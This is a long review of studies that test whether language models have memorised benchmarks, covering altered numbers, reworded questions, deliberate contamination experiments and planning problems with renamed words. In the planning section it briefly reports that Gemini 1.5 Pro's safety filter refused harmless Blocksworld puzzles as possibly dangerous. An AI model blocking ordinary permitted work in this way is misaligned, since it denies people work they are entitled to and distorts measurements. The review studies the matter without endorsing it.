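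The form of the prompt sometimes affected scores much more than disguising the questions did. Llama-3-8B's score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% when the researchers rephrased the solved examples in the prompt, and the model often gave no answer. With the standard prompt, new names and numbers lowered its score by less than 8 points.

### New stories around the same numbers

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, did the reverse of GSM-Symbolic, keeping the numbers and the answer but changing the story. Language models rewrote the same 100 questions, working from either the question or its worked solution. A problem about a plague infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. Software checked that the numbers matched, and people reviewed every variant in the published set. The researchers then tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort,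 giving 14 sets of results.

In the paper's main result, the scores of all 14 models fell significantly, by an average of 4.0 points. This result comes from what the paper calls the medium configuration, in which three other models first answered each variant. If all three got it right, the medium filter kept the variant only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The strictest filter discarded every variant that all three got right.

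| Filter | Variants left | Average fall (points) | Significant falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 | 11 of 14 |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 | 14 of 14 |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 | 14 of 14 |

The filter removed easy questions from the variants but was not applied to the originals, so it would have lowered scores on the variants even if they were perfect paraphrases. The 2.3-point fall measured without the filter is therefore the fairest estimate of the new stories' effect. Ordinary paraphrases of the same questions lowered scores by 1.2 points on average, and the drop was not significant for any model.

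Some of the new versions change the problem slightly. The reviewers checked that each variant kept the important numbers, fitted the answer and made sense, but they didn't check that it was equally hard. In one variant, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store and spends all but $11. In a harder variant, she "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The solver now has to work out a percentage, and the question is ambiguous because the answer is 1,088 baskets if she started with $1,100 but 1,099 if she spent $1,100. Singh and colleagues list extra conversions like this among the main causes of failure, along with confusion between dollars and cents.

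The method works less well on some other kinds of test. New stories lowered scores by about 5 points on a set of logic puzzles about schedules, published in 2022, but did not lower them on a data-description benchmark from late 2025. Singh and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the older puzzles, but faulty questions could also explain some of the drop. In their example of a rewritten puzzle, a restaurant has its happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm. The option marked as correct for the two together is 2pm to 8pm, even though dinner ends at 10pm.

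GSM-SEM keeps the original answer to each problem, so a model can still benefit from having memorised it. While checking their variants, Singh and colleagues found a faulty one in which a peach drink is 60% water, instead of four-sixths as in the original problem. Llama-4-Maverick gave the original's answer, 14 litres, and its working included a multiplication by two-thirds, which does not appear in the variant. GSM-SEM is therefore better evidence of how models cope with an unfamiliar story than of how much they have memorised.

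*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 questions, nearly all with the original numbers and answers. The changes included rewording, typing errors, new formatting and irrelevant sentences. For the two stronger of the four models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of these changes lowered the score by more than 3 points, even though the most heavily altered versions count most towards the score. This is consistent with GSM-SEM's unfiltered result.

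The weaker models were sensitive to different changes. Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 89% to 68%, while rewording lowered it only to 87%. Irrelevant sentences had little effect on Phi4-mini's score, but typing errors lowered it from 72% to 47%. As with the unfamiliar labels that lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, one model's results could not be used to predict the other's.

### Clauses that don't matter

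Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported much larger falls in scores when problems included irrelevant information. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. With clauses like this added to the GSM-Symbolic questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause usually didn't help.

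These clauses were meant to look relevant, which may be why they hurt performance more than Golsefid's sentences did. A few are arguably relevant. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" part of the purchase. The intended answer counts the donated items, but a careful person might leave them out.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem does little to stop a model from using a memorised answer, because the correct answer stays the same. But it does require the model to decide which facts matter. School problems rarely require this, although most office work does, so on a test of school arithmetic the added difficulty is arguably construct-irrelevant, meaning that it isn't part of the skill being tested.

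### When the old method stops working

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares easy edits, which leave a problem solvable by its original method, with hard edits, which make that method fail. It uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. PhD students wrote an easy and a hard version of each problem, both with a new answer and wording close to the original.

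In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them will give talks. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the talks have an order, and the first and third speakers must both sit next to the second. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its mistakes, it treated the problem as if it were the original.

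| Model | Original (% right) | Easy edit (% right) | Hard edit (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The hard edits change the solution, so they are not disguises, and they would presumably make the problems harder even for a solver who had never seen the originals. The 16 points that o1-mini lost therefore don't measure memorisation. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to the misuse of a memorised method.

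Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the easy edits. With the hard edits, it corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, so most models gained less than 5 points. Knowing the original can evidently mislead a model when the edited problem needs a different method, and a contaminated model might then do worse than an uncontaminated one.

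The easy edits give some of the clearest evidence of memorisation because MATH has a training part, which developers are free to use, and a test part. MetaMath-13B, which its developers trained on rewritten versions of published problems, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% when problems from the training part were edited, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test part. Added difficulty can't easily explain this contrast, since both parts had the same kind of edits. The contrast is also far too large to be chance. Llama-3.1-8B fell by 9.8 points on the training part and rose by 1.7 on the test part, while o1-mini did not fall by as much as 1 point on either.

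### New problems and newer models

In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues collected newly written problems for GSM1k instead of editing existing ones. The problems matched GSM8K in style and complexity, but models had no originals to remember. According to Golsefid, researchers who run re-tests of this kind attribute part of the fall in scores to memorisation. The comparison depends on how closely the two tests match in difficulty, which outsiders could not check when Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote because GSM1k was not public.

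The newest models in any of these experiments are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. In Singh and colleagues' tests on GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers lowered scores by 2.4 points on average. The drop was significant in 7 of the 14 sets of results. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 1.3 points and GPT-5.1 lost 5.2. There is no obvious reason why GPT-5.1 should have memorised so much more than GPT-5.

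Faulty questions start to matter when models get about 97% of the originals right, as these did. Singh and colleagues found GSM-Symbolic variants in which a man catches four or six cod and sells them by weight, but the problem gives the weights of only three. The template evidently let the number of fish vary when it should have stayed at three. If a model fails every variant from one broken template, its score drops by one point, a large part of an average fall of 2.4 points.

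Competition problems of this level are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. Vals AI no longer adds new models to *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard based on MATH, because scores have levelled off near the top. Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026 with 96.4%. For current models, changing the numbers would be more informative on problems they still often get wrong.

### What new numbers remove and what they add

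Changing the numbers stops a model from benefiting from a memorised answer, or from a memorised solution that it can only copy out, as Schaeffer's small models did. A model still has an advantage if it has learned the method from the original problem or practised the benchmark's style of question. Most of the wording also stays the same, so the text is still familiar.

New numbers mainly make the arithmetic harder, and evaluators can largely avoid this by drawing the new values from the same range as the old ones, checking that every variant still makes sense, and letting models use a calculator or write code. With these precautions, comparing published problems with unpublished ones gives a much cleaner estimate of memorisation. MetaMath's results on the two parts of MATH come close to such a comparison.

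## Rewording exam questions: the trade between sameness and protection

Most exam questions have no numbers to change. ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, includes a multiple-choice question about the Sun's effect on the oceans. An evaluator could reword it, translate it, shuffle the options or write a related question. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 such methods. They contaminated the models themselves by training them on the questions, so they could test each model before and after.

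### Contaminating clean models on purpose

Sun and colleagues started with 14 open models and checked each for signs that it had been trained on the tests. They checked whether the model assigned unusually high probability to even the least predictable words in the questions, whether it assigned higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, and whether it could fill in a wrong answer option that the researchers had hidden. Ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, passed every check. Some of them may still have been trained on the tests, because checks based on word probabilities can do no better than guessing, according to a survey cited in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026).

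The experiment used five benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (whether models give truthful answers) and RepliQA (questions about fictional entities). RepliQA came out in December 2024, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it.

GPT-4o rewrote the questions. The researchers then trained each model on the originals in two ways. Mild contamination, meant to imitate carelessness, was one pass through a mixture of three copies of a benchmark and 20,000 ordinary training examples. Intensive contamination, meant to imitate cheating, was three passes through the benchmark alone. It raised MMLU scores by between 4 and 19 points and one model's RepliQA score by 93 points.

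### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Earlier evaluations of disguises mostly compared overall scores. Sun and colleagues compared results question by question, recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The normalised Hamming distance between two lists of results is the share of questions on which they differ:

$$H(x,y)=\frac{\text{number of questions where }x_i\text{ and }y_i\text{ differ}}{n}$$

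Here $n$ is the total number of questions, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two results for question $i$. The two measures are

$$\text{Fidelity}=1-H\big(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\big)$$

$$\text{Resistance}=1-H\big(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\big)$$

where $R(M,D)$ is the list of results for a clean model $M$ on the original benchmark $D$. $D^S$ is the disguised version, and $M^D$ is the same model after training on the originals.

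Suppose a clean model's results on five questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, are 11100 on the originals and 00111 on the disguised versions. It scores 60% on both, but the results match only on the middle question, so fidelity is 0.2. If training on the originals then changes the disguised results to 10111, one result in five has changed, so resistance is 0.8.

A good disguise needs both fidelity to the original test and resistance to memorisation. Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no resistance. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test might give high resistance, but the scores would no longer measure arithmetic.

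### Small edits, heavy rewriting and new questions

The table shows what some of the methods did to the question about the Sun and gives their average scores on MMLU. The resistance scores are for intensive contamination.

| Method | What happens to the question | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" | 1.000 | 0.852 |
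| Irrelevant context | A meaningless web link appears in front of it | 0.948 | 0.860 |
| Synonyms | "Describes the effect" becomes "outlines the impact" | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Typing errors | "Effect" becomes "efect", and so on | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Shuffled options | The right answer moves from A to B | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Translation | The question and options are in Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| MPA | It gains an introduction, new wording and an extra wrong option, and the options are reworded and shuffled | 0.686 | 0.889 |
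| Mimicking | A new question asks about the Moon and the tides | 0.696 | 0.893 |
| Analysis extension | A new question asks how sunlight, currents and temperature gradients affect the climate | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Small edits mostly kept fidelity near or above 0.9 but added almost no resistance. MPA, named after "meta probing agents", combines six changes and gave more resistance but greatly reduced fidelity. New questions derived from the originals were the most resistant, with a resistance of 0.979 on ARC after mild contamination and a fidelity of 0.766.

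Of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning, some, including MPA, were significantly more resistant than leaving the question unchanged on some benchmarks, but none was on all of them. All four methods that produce new questions were significantly more resistant on both ARC and MMLU, the only benchmarks on which Sun and colleagues tried them.

### Rewrites that became different questions

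Some of the rewrites changed the meaning of the question. One TruthfulQA question asks at what age you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. The MPA version specifies the United States but keeps the old answer, so a model that correctly answers 18 is marked wrong.

One ARC question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The analysis extension of this question asks how these products compare with those of other acid-base reactions. A pupil could know the products of this one reaction without knowing the general pattern.

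The model that rewrites the questions also supplies the new answers. One MMLU question asks whether two actions, including abandoning one's family, are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards. GPT-4o turned this into a question about the philosophical definition of "moral wrong" and chose the option about breaking a universal law. A human expert chose the one about fairness and justice. Philosophers disagree about the definition, so the new question arguably has no correct answer.

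### How much agreement is chance

Results on two unrelated tests will match on some questions by chance. If a model gets a share $p$ of one test right and a share $q$ of the other, and we pair the questions at random, its results match with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With 70% on both tests, this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A fidelity of 0.686 therefore represents less agreement than it seems to.

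The clean models' accuracy on MMLU can be calculated from other figures in the paper. After mild contamination, Llama-3.2-3B's results changed on 12.7% of the original questions, and its score rose by 5.1 points. So 8.9% of the results must have gone from wrong to right and 3.8% from right to wrong. That 3.8% was 6.8% of the questions the model answered correctly before contamination, so its clean accuracy was about 56%.

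The same calculation gives an average accuracy of about 67% for the ten models. If MPA's disguised version is as hard as the original, chance agreement averages about 0.58, and MPA's fidelity is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If MPA lowers accuracy to 55%, chance agreement is about 0.52, and its fidelity is closer to a third of the way. MPA even had slightly lower fidelity than mimicking, which deliberately produces questions about something else.

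The fidelity scores on RepliQA are almost meaningless. Every method scored above 0.95, but the clean models got only about 3.5% of the original questions right, so chance agreement alone would give about 0.93. Translating RepliQA into Chinese also gave a resistance of about 0.96, but turning the questions into gibberish would score just as well on both measures, because models would fail nearly all of them before and after contamination.

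### Why fidelity can be low

Fidelity can be well below 1 even if the disguised questions test the same ability. Suppose a model knows the answers to 56% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, which gives it a score of 67%. If it guesses afresh on the disguised version, its results on the guessed questions match with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. Fidelity is then 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.625, or about 0.84, though both versions test the same knowledge. Shuffling the options on MMLU gave a fidelity of 0.814, so guessing could explain most of the shortfall from 1.

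Shuffling may also explain much of MPA's low fidelity. A related method, ITD, makes the same wording changes as MPA but doesn't shuffle the options or add a wrong one. Its fidelity on MMLU was 0.836.

Models' answers also vary with wording when questions aren't multiple choice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions and gave them to 13 models, with randomness turned off. People compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing. Average accuracy mostly changed by 5 points or less, but some models' answers switched between right and wrong on up to 23% of questions.

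Models also got some reworded questions right after failing the originals, which lost memorisation can't explain. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and an average of 89.7% across all the wordings. It scored 93.6% when the researchers counted only its most common answer to each question. Testing several wordings of each question and using the most common answer would therefore remove some of the noise that lowers fidelity.

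Low fidelity can also mean the disguised questions are harder. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that rewording HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, lowered uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) raises memorisation as a possible reason for lower scores on reworded ARC questions, but the study did not check for contamination, and some of its rewordings changed the questions' meaning.

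A fidelity score counts changes in either direction alike, but the direction helps to separate these explanations. If the disguised questions are just harder, most changes will be from right to wrong. Noise produces changes both ways and shrinks when the evaluator averages over several wordings. If changes both ways persist across wordings, the disguised questions may be testing a different ability.

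Fidelity also uses the original benchmark as the standard. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found errors in MMLU and GSM8K. Correcting a wrong answer or clarifying an ambiguous question would lower fidelity even though it improved the test.

### What resistance counts

Resistance has a similar weakness, because training changes a model's answers for reasons other than memorisation. Mild contamination with GSM8K raised Falcon3-10B's score by 0.8 points but changed about 18% of its results, with nearly as many answers going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A better measure would subtract the changes that similar training causes on questions the model has not seen.

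One suspicious result also distorts the ARC averages. After intensive contamination, average resistance was 0.870 with unchanged questions and 0.902 with synonyms. Nearly all of this difference comes from Yi-1.5-6B, whose reported gain on the original questions was 40 points. Its results after mild contamination imply that it already got about 80% of them right before contamination, so it could have gained at most about 20 points. Without Yi-1.5-6B, the averages are 0.905 and 0.909.

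### How much of a leak survives rewording

Opoku and Banahene measured more directly how much of the benefit of contamination rewording removes. They took 200 GSM8K questions, trained four small models on 100 of them, and used the other 100 to control for the general effects of training. The reworded questions kept the original numbers and answers and were not used in training.

Training on a question raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on the rewordings, so about 76% of the gain carried over (95% interval: 50% to 113%). This share varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B gained 12.5 points on the original wording and 4 on the rewordings, while StableLM-2-1.6B gained slightly more on the rewordings (21 points) than on the original wording (18).

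This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that small edits give little protection. It also means that an evaluator who uses the fall in score after rewording to measure the effect of contamination could badly underestimate it. In this experiment, the evaluator would have estimated an average effect of 6 points, when contamination had added 25.

On ARC, rewording reduced StableLM-2-1.6B's gain from leaked questions only when the options changed too. The gain was 49 points with the original wording, 51 when Opoku and Banahene reworded only the question, and 24 when they reworded the options as well. A model that has memorised the text of the right option can still recognise it under a new question.

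The ARC figures come from a second attempt, which Opoku and Banahene ran although they had planned to stop after the first. In the first attempt, the training examples gave the letter of the right option, but the test compared the probabilities of the options' text. Training lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 18 points. So the effect of a leak can depend on the form in which the answers appear in training.

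All four models had under 2 billion parameters and were trained on a high concentration of test questions, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. Contamination this heavy does occur outside experiments, though. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA along with their answers.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes a newer approach to undoing contamination, which trains a generator to make very small perturbations while the model is taking the test. The aim is to bring a contaminated model's results close to those of its clean version without lowering its scores on other tests. The paper's tests cover leaked questions, rewordings of them and other questions from the same benchmark. Checking that the approach works requires the clean version, which outside evaluators rarely have.

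### Whether rewording changes the ranking

Many people use benchmarks only to compare models, and rewording seems to affect rankings much less than scores. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original questions from four benchmarks, then again on reworded versions. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means identical orders and -1 means opposite ones, and no model moved more than three places. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a larger test, with rewordings of almost 54,000 questions. According to Faghih and colleagues, scores fell significantly but rankings largely held.

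A correlation this high is weaker evidence than it looks that the rankings are free of contamination effects. The 47 models range from very weak to fairly strong, so almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the same order. And if most of the benefit of contamination survives rewording, the original and reworded rankings could be distorted in the same way.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked the models on newly written questions, which should not share that distortion. The rank correlation with the original ranking was still 0.972 overall, but 0.862 on HellaSwag. However, most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and contamination changes a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. When Xiao and Cheng added a model that its developers had deliberately contaminated with GSM8K, it fell 17 places on the reworded questions. A model trained on the rewordings rose three places,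 and its contamination was detectable only on the new questions.

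## Planning problems with their words replaced

Rewording a question keeps most of its vocabulary. A harsher disguise replaces the key words with unrelated or meaningless ones, as in the florp version of the robe problem. Much of the evidence about this disguise comes from planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Their rules are exact, so software can check any plan, and researchers can prove that new words leave the logic unchanged.

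### Three blocks in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard planning domain, meaning a set of rules that many problems share. A hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

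*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks. Block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with B on A and A on C. This takes six actions, which the accompanying table shows in three vocabularies.

| Step | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | xavirm C A |
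| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | jchntg C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | tltezi A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C | deesdu A C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B | tltezi B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A | deesdu B A |

The misleading words come from Mystery Blocksworld, a benchmark that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PlanBench*. The benchmark also renames the predicates, the words that describe a situation. "C is on A" becomes "C craves A", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and a block on the table is a "planet". The prompt still gives all the rules, so a solver can work out what attacking an object does without knowing that it means picking up a block.

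Every word has exactly one replacement and the rules are otherwise unchanged, so a plan works in the plain version if and only if its translation works in the disguised one. The change does not affect a classical planner, which is a program that searches through the possible actions using only the rules. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems in every vocabulary. In 1998, the computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the entrants' programs did not depend on knowing particular domains.

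### From one problem in 600 to half of them

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the 600 problems, which have three to five blocks each. GPT-4 solved 210 in plain English, 1 with the misleading words and none with random strings. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, because a model that was reasoning should still solve the problems after the names change.

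The researchers also gave 50 people one plain problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. None of them saw the disguised version, so the result doesn't show how well a capable human planner would do with words like "attack" and "feast". People often find a familiar version of a problem easier than an abstract one.

The two English prompts also differed in how they presented the rules. The plain prompt explains them in ordinary sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists which facts each action needs and changes. A fairer comparison writes both versions in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs take as input. Switching the plain version from English to PDDL halved GPT-4's score, to 106 problems solved, and replacing the words with misleading ones cut it to 3.

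A score this close to zero shows that GPT-4 could not solve the disguised problems, but it shows little about why. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) added a dictionary to the prompt so that GPT-4 could translate the puzzle back into one about blocks. GPT-4 then solved only 10% of the problems. If missing meaning had been the only obstacle, the dictionary should have helped much more. GPT-4 may have been unable to translate and plan at the same time.

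The misleading words caused a different problem for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave no answers because its safety filter flagged the puzzles as possibly dangerous. An evaluator who marked the missing answers wrong would have been measuring the model's safety filter rather than its ability to plan.

In the same paper, the researchers tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the misleading ones. The misleading words had been public since 2022, so the researchers also made a version with new random strings, in case o1-preview had trained on the misleading one. It solved 37.3% of these. The further drop could mean it had seen the misleading version before, but the new prompts also had a different layout, which could have affected the result. With random strings, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it never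 did with the plain ones.

Results were similar in a second domain, Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of those whose words were replaced with random strings. Its average time per problem rose from 84 to 167 seconds.

### The choice of new words

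Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how much the particular words matter. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, 300 four-block problems in up to 20 disguised vocabularies. It solved 96% of the plain versions. The table shows its results for some of the disguised versions.

| Words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
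| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |

An evaluator could therefore report almost any score between 5% and 65% for the same model on the same problems. QwQ-32B did best with random strings, which look like the most thorough disguise, because it identified the task as Blocksworld in its written reasoning and translated the strings back. Its reasoning took about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other vocabularies. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that the model's training data included some disguised version of Blocksworld, which would mean that a disguise meant to prevent memorisation was already familiar to the model.

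The researchers suggest that words which belong together, such as gardening terms, make it harder for the model to set aside their usual meanings. The cooking words fit this explanation less well, since the model did about as well with them as with pure nonsense. Better evidence that the usual meanings interfere is that accuracy went up when the researchers added random noise to the model's early internal representations of the new words. Noise damages these representations, so it should help only if the model is better off without some of what they contain.

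Misleading words therefore remove a helpful hint and add a false one. The false hint makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to planning, which is a flaw unless the evaluator wants to test how well a model ignores misleading language. Meaningless words avoid this flaw, as long as the model hasn't seen the trick before.

QwQ-32B partly overcame the disguise as it reasoned. Its internal representations of words with the same role, such as "attack" and "plant", grew more alike over the first 7,000 or so tokens. When the researchers inserted later representations, averaged across vocabularies, at an earlier stage, accuracy rose by up to 11 points, depending on the vocabulary. So the model seems to use part of its reasoning to work out what the words mean in the puzzle. It used an average of about 16,200 tokens in the "attack" version, compared with 3,600 in plain Blocksworld. The researchers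 allowed at most 24,576 tokens, so some attempts may have failed because they reached the limit.

### New problems from a planning competition

PlanBench's problems are small and public. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a harder test with 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each task had two versions, both written in PDDL, and the disguised version used random strings as the names of all actions, predicates and objects. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a validation program checked the plans.

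| Solver | Plain names (tasks solved) | Random strings (tasks solved) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | -6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | -13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | -26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | -12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | -41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | -100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The tasks were new, so no model could have memorised their answers, yet GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer of them when the names were changed. Something other than memorisation must have caused the drop, such as the loss of helpful meanings or the difficulty of keeping track of random strings. An evaluator who saw the same drop on an old public benchmark could easily have blamed contamination.

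The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the disguise changed how they compare with classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with plain names and 3 fewer with random strings. These margins are small, and each planner had only 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks is also an imprecise estimate. If its result changed on 60 of the 360 tasks, in either direction, the standard error of the loss would be about 8 tasks. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are much too large to be due to chance.

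Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The small drop in its score therefore understates how much harder it found them. A lower token limit would probably have made the drop larger. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a robot planning system built around a language model, reports that misleading words also made Qwen3-32B's reasoning longer, and that the system needed a larger token budget to do well on tasks containing them.

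*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two other recent models on PlanBench. On Logistics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8% with plain names and 97.5% with misleading ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. There were only 50 problems of each kind, and another language model judged the plans by comparing them with a reference answer, so it could have marked a valid alternative wrong. When the judge marked the same GPT-5.4 answers again, the scores moved by up to 10 points, which is too little to explain a fall of 42 points. But GPT-5.4's score with plain names is about half of what o1-preview achieved in 2024, so something about the settings or the marking probably held it back. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.4, but it is a reason not to assume that every recent model copes with renaming as well as Gemini does.

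### Recognising the hidden problem

New names hide a domain's vocabulary but keep its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the disguised tasks to see whether it recognised each domain. It consistently recognised four domains and never recognised the other four. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the rules for pushing boxes around a grid.

| Domain | What the solver does | Identified under disguise | Plain names (of 45) | Random strings (of 45) |
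|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restacks blocks | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Has robots paint a pattern on tiles | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes to their places | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Delivers packages by vehicle | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Makes and serves sandwiches | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Takes lift passengers to their floors | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collects samples and images on a planet | No | 16 | 15 |
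| Spanner | Gathers spanners to tighten nuts | No | 45 | 44 |

A model that recognises Blocksworld can use a strategy it already knows, such as putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. With the words replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 7 fewer tasks both in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in those it did not (134, down from 141). If it had depended on known strategies, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall of known domains can't fully explain its performance.

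This is good evidence, but the two groups contain different kinds of task, and recognition may matter more in some than in others. A model might also use knowledge of a domain without naming the domain in its reasoning. The same check was impossible for GPT-5, whose reasoning is hidden.

### Renaming a few words at a time

Most experiments replace all the words at once. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) instead replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 Blocksworld tasks and checked each plan by simulating it.

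| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

With all the names replaced, the model solved 16 tasks instead of 27. It always attempted a plan, so refusals did not cause the decline. The overall decline is probably real, but 40 tasks are too few to show whether performance falls a little with each replaced name or drops sharply once about half of them are replaced.

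Qwen 2.5-72B kept more than half of its original score when every name was replaced, whereas GPT-4 had kept almost none. One likely reason is that the tasks were easier, since the researchers used only tasks that a simple search could solve within a fixed limit.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall to how easily the model could interpret the words. The tasks were logically identical, so it is fair to rule out harder planning as the cause. However, some failures may be wording errors. A plan counted as wrong if it used a name missing from the renamed rules, so a model that found the right moves but wrote "stack" instead of the new name would have failed.

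### Dependence on words or missing information

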